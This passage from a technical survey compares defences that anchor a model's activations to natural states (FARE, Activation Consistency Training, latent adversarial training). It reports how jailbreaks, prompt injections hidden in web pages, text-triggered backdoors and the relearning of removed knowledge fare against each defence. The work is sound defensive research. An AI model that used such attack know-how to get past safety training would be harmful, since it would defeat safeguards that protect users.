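Restoring normal behaviour with FARE removed most of the attack's effect on harmful requests but left LLaVA's ordinary failures in place. With the original encoder, LLaVA gave harmful answers to 12 of 40 test requests when the accompanying image had not been attacked, and to 24 when it contained an attack of up to 16/255. With the FARE encoder, the figures were 13 and 15. The ordinary failures probably come mainly from the language model, which FARE doesn't change, so they are not necessarily copied from CLIP.

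The match is also imperfect, especially on images unlike the ImageNet photographs used for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning at 4/255 reduced the encoder's clean accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, from 62.6% to 18.3%. A fixed reference provides limited help on inputs where the two models are never compared during training.

### Activation Consistency Training

Similarly, someone can rewrite a prompt to change a language model's behaviour. A jailbreak disguises a request that the model would normally refuse. A prompt injection hides an instruction in material the model is meant to process, such as a web page. Activation Consistency Training (ACT) trains the model to have the same activations for the altered prompt as for the clean one.

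Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, credit Irpan and colleagues (2025) with introducing the method, and test it on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. For each pair of prompts, the loss is

L_ACT = Σ over layers l and positions t of ‖ h_new(altered)[l, t] − h_orig(clean)[l, t] ‖²

Here h[l, t] is the hidden state at layer l for the token (a word or piece of a word) at position t. The clean activations come from a frozen copy of the original model, as in FARE. Two differently worded prompts rarely have tokens in common, so the loss covers only the last few tokens, typically about six, which are the formatting markers that end the user's turn and open the model's reply.

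Training needs pairs of prompts but no example answers to imitate. A second term applies the same loss to ordinary prompts, using the clean version as both prompts in the pair, which discourages the model from changing how it responds to harmless requests. For jailbreaks, Shah and colleagues used only about 100 harmful pairs and 100 harmless prompts per model.

Unlike FARE, ACT does not search for the worst altered prompt during training, so strong tests are especially important. Shah and colleagues trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. They compared ACT with BCT, which instead trains the model to reproduce its original answer to the clean prompt. The table shows the share of harmful requests on which the attacker succeeded at least once in 40 attempts, and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

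| Model | Attack success: undefended | ACT | BCT | MMLU: undefended | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 83.1% | 75.2% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% | 30% | 80.3% | 75.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 14% | 36% | 60.9% | 57.4% | 58.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 33% | 57% | 69.6% | 66.9% | 69.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 0% | 15% | 75.9% | 70.1% | 73.5% |

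On every model, ACT was at least as robust as BCT but lost more general knowledge, between 2.7 and 7.9 points. The activations at those few positions evidently affect much more than the decision to refuse, and the term for ordinary prompts did not fully protect them.

Prompt injection was harder to prevent. On one set of fixed attacks, ACT reduced the success rate against Qwen3-8B from 64.8% to 0.7%. An attacker trained against the defended model still succeeded on 59.3% of examples within eight tries, compared with 94.4% for BCT. On Gemma-4-E4B, both defences failed almost completely. These attackers could see only the models' responses, and Shah and colleagues did not test gradient-based attacks.

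ACT applies its loss just before the model starts to reason, which may explain part of its advantage. Shah and colleagues replaced the defended models' reasoning with reasoning from the original model that favoured a harmful answer. Models trained with ACT still refused at least 98% of the time, whereas most of those trained with BCT followed that reasoning.

Whether ACT restores the activations of each clean prompt is less certain. Shah and colleagues averaged the difference between the trained and original models' activations to get a single direction at each layer. In Qwen3-8B, adding this direction to the original model made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the trained model made it comply. The two Qwen models were the only ones in which adding and subtracting the direction both had a clear effect. Still, the result suggests that training may teach a general shift towards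 refusal, which would reduce the loss because most of the clean harmful requests lead to refusal anyway. To distinguish a general shift from restoring each prompt's activations, one could check whether the activations of a disguised request end up closer to those of its own plain version than to those of other plain requests that the model refuses.

Like FARE, ACT can copy the original model's faults, because it assumes that the original model handles the clean prompt well. If the original model answers a harmful request when someone asks plainly, matching its activations would teach the trained model to answer the disguised version too.

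### Keeping patched states near natural ones

Researchers who patch activations to study a network usually want to leave the network unchanged, but they can choose patches that produce more natural states. Grant and colleagues do this with the Counterfactual Latent loss, which compares each patched state with natural states that have the properties the patch was meant to create.

Suppose a hidden state represents an animal and its surroundings, and a researcher takes the animal from a state for "cat indoors" and puts it into one for "dog outdoors". If the patch works, the result should represent a cat outdoors. The target, F_target, is the average of natural states that represent a cat outdoors, and the loss is

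L_CL = ½ ‖F_patched − F_target‖² − ½ cos(F_patched, F_target)

The squared distance depends on both length and direction, and the cosine gives extra weight to direction. A perfect match gives a loss of −½. Grant and colleagues multiply this loss by a small weight and add it to the usual loss, which rewards patches that produce the intended output. Training changes only the alignment, the learned rule that determines which part of the state to swap.

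They first added the loss to an existing experiment on a language model with 7 billion parameters. With small weights on the loss, patched states moved closer to natural ones, and the patches changed the output as intended at least as often as before. For this experiment they generated a suitable text for every patch, so each target was a state the model had produced, whereas an average of many states might not be one.

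They then changed the loss to compare only the parts of the state that carry the chosen variables, and used it without the loss for correct output. They tested this on artificial hidden states with two meaningful dimensions and 16 noise dimensions, which a small network sorted into ten classes. The table compares alignments trained with each loss. The distance is the earth mover's distance between patched and natural states along the meaningful dimensions.

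| Training loss | Distance from natural states | Patches with the intended output |
|---|---|---|
| Correct output only | 0.032 | 99.7% |
| Modified Counterfactual Latent loss only | 0.007 | 99.88% |

The distance fell by more than three quarters with no loss of accuracy. The alignments also worked better on classes they hadn't been trained on. This result is more useful, because nearly perfect scores on familiar classes leave little room for improvement. But these tasks are very simple, and the researchers knew in advance which variables the states contained. Someone exploring an unfamiliar network may not know which natural states to use as the target.

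Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the distance does not rule out hidden pathways. In the two-unit ReLU network, the impossible state (0.95, 0.1) is only 0.1 from a natural one, yet it activates a later unit that no permitted input activates. They therefore suggest a rough check of the change's effect. The check fits a flat surface through the natural states nearest to the patched one, measures the patched state's displacement from that surface, and adds that displacement to many natural states. If the output barely changes, the displacement counts as harmless, though the check could miss a pathway that matters only in an untested context.

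### Latent adversarial training of language models

Latent adversarial training uses natural activations as the centre of its attacks, but what it preserves is the model's behaviour. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use a targeted version. The image methods described earlier look for any hidden change that increases the loss. Here the attacker looks for one that produces a particular harmful answer, y_bad:

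min over ‖d‖ ≤ r of L( f_l+(F_natural + d), y_bad )

The trainer then updates the model to give a harmless answer, y_good, despite that change:

min over θ of L( f_l+(F_natural + d), y_good ) + a term for benign data

These formulas show one layer, but Sheshadri and colleagues usually attack four, spaced evenly through the model, with a separate limit for each. They change only the activations for the prompt, not the answer. For the benign term, they either alternate adversarial training with ordinary training on harmless conversations or use a KL penalty that keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's. The KL penalty generally worked better.

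The benign term applies only to unperturbed states, so it doesn't make the perturbed ones natural. Suppose the attack on the cat-and-dog network changes (3, 1) to (2, −1) at a layer that never produces negative values. The benign term constrains the answer at (3, 1), but training still includes the impossible state (2, −1).

Even the natural activations can change under a KL penalty if the output stays the same. If the network computes its probabilities from the difference between its two activations, moving a clean picture's activations from (3, 1) to (8, 6) leaves the output unchanged. The KL penalty is then zero, while FARE's squared distance is 5² + 5² = 50. Latent adversarial training measures each perturbation from the current model's activations on the clean input, so this reference point can drift during training, whereas FARE and ACT use frozen activations.

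### What latent training achieved and what it cost

Sheshadri and colleagues tested jailbreak resistance with plain harmful requests and five kinds of attack. On Llama-3-8B, the average success rate across the six tests was 19.6% for the original model, 6.0% after ordinary training to refuse, and 1.8% after training that also perturbed the embeddings and hidden layers. The MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. They did not test Llama-3 with perturbed embeddings alone, so these figures don't show how much perturbing the hidden layers contributed. They made that comparison on Llama-2, where adding hidden-layer perturbations gave the best average robustness.

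The original Llama-3 model complied with 8.6% of the plain harmful requests, while the trained model complied with none. A method that copied the original's activations on those requests would have preserved its harmful compliance. Targeted latent training can correct this because people choose the harmless answer, although the KL penalty still trains the model to copy the original's answers to benign prompts, including any mistakes.

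The method also helped against trojans (backdoors) triggered by short strings of text in the prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues trained five affected models without using the triggers, then scored the safety of their answers when the trigger was present. One model's score rose from −12.9 to −8.7 with ordinary preference training, and to 2.7 with latent training. This is good evidence that hidden perturbations can substitute for an unknown input. MMLU scores were less than one point lower than with preference training alone.

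Results were weaker for unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge. RMU, one of the methods extended with latent training, uses both a natural and an artificial reference. It keeps activations for ordinary text unchanged and pushes those for dangerous text towards a random vector. Adding latent training reduced accuracy on questions about cyberattacks from 28.4% to 24.4%, about the level of guessing, but also lowered the MMLU score by 1.2 points. The knowledge was still easy to recover. Repeated training on just two examples closed an average of 59.9% of the gap to the original model if latent training had been used, and 74.7% if it had not. The perturbations apparently made the knowledge harder to reach without removing most of it.

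All these models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the results depended on the choice of layers, data and perturbation limit. Sheshadri and colleagues also managed to jailbreak the trained Llama-3 model by hand. The automatic grader sometimes counted failed attacks as successes, so the true success rates may be lower than reported.

### Later versions for classifiers and private data

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies latent training to language models that classify text. The loss adds the ordinary classification error on clean text to the error at the worst hidden state within the limit. The clean term uses the correct label instead of the original model's answer, so it does not copy the original model's mistakes but does require labelled data.

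Their method also preserves part of every hidden state by design. It freezes the original model and trains only a small edit to the state h at one layer:

h_edited = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The edit can change h only along the few directions given by the rows of R, and W and b determine the new values along them. If h is (3, 1) and R selects only the first activation, the edit can replace the 3 with any number but cannot change the 1. This preserves activations more strictly than a penalty does, but it applies equally to natural and attacked states, so any damage outside the chosen directions also remains at that layer.

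He and colleagues assume in their analysis that the edit brings an attacked state close to the clean one. They prove that repairing only the last token is not enough, because later layers can still pick up the attack from earlier tokens. But the training loss rewards the right label and does not measure closeness to the clean state. An edit could therefore make the model classify attacked text correctly without bringing its state close to the clean one.

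The edit trains only 0.0118% as many parameters as the full model has, and a smaller copy of the model generates the attacks. Together these changes reduce the computation per training step by 29.6% on average, but He and colleagues report a moderate loss of robustness.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* uses latent training to stop a model from repeating private information in its input. The complete system lost less than 6 points of performance on other tasks. The training targets word-for-word repetition, and a separate monitor checks for answers that reveal the same information in other words. Evidently, a model can learn to avoid one form of an unwanted output while its hidden states still contain everything needed to produce another form.

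### What each method holds fixed

The table compares the methods by the reference they use. "Reachable" means that some permitted input produces the altered states used by the method.

| Method | What it holds fixed | Altered states reachable? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel noise (Kim and colleagues) | Base: noise centred on F_natural | Not guaranteed | The true label guides the choice of channels |
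| Worst-case feature game | Base: F_natural + g(Z) | Not guaranteed | No limit on the change to any one picture, and Z may reveal the label |
| FARE (Schlarmann and colleagues) | Target: the original encoder's clean embedding | Yes, from attacked pictures | Can copy the original's mistakes |
| ACT (Shah and colleagues) | Target: the original model's activations on the clean prompt | Yes, from altered prompts | Can copy mistakes, and lowers general knowledge scores |
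| Counterfactual Latent loss (Grant and colleagues) | Distribution: natural states with the intended properties | Not guaranteed, but closer to natural states | Requires known variables and can miss hidden pathways |
| Targeted latent training (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Behaviour: answers to benign prompts | Not guaranteed | Natural activations can drift |
| Latent training with a small edit (He and colleagues) | Behaviour: correct labels on clean text, with the original model frozen | Not guaranteed | Less robust than full latent training |
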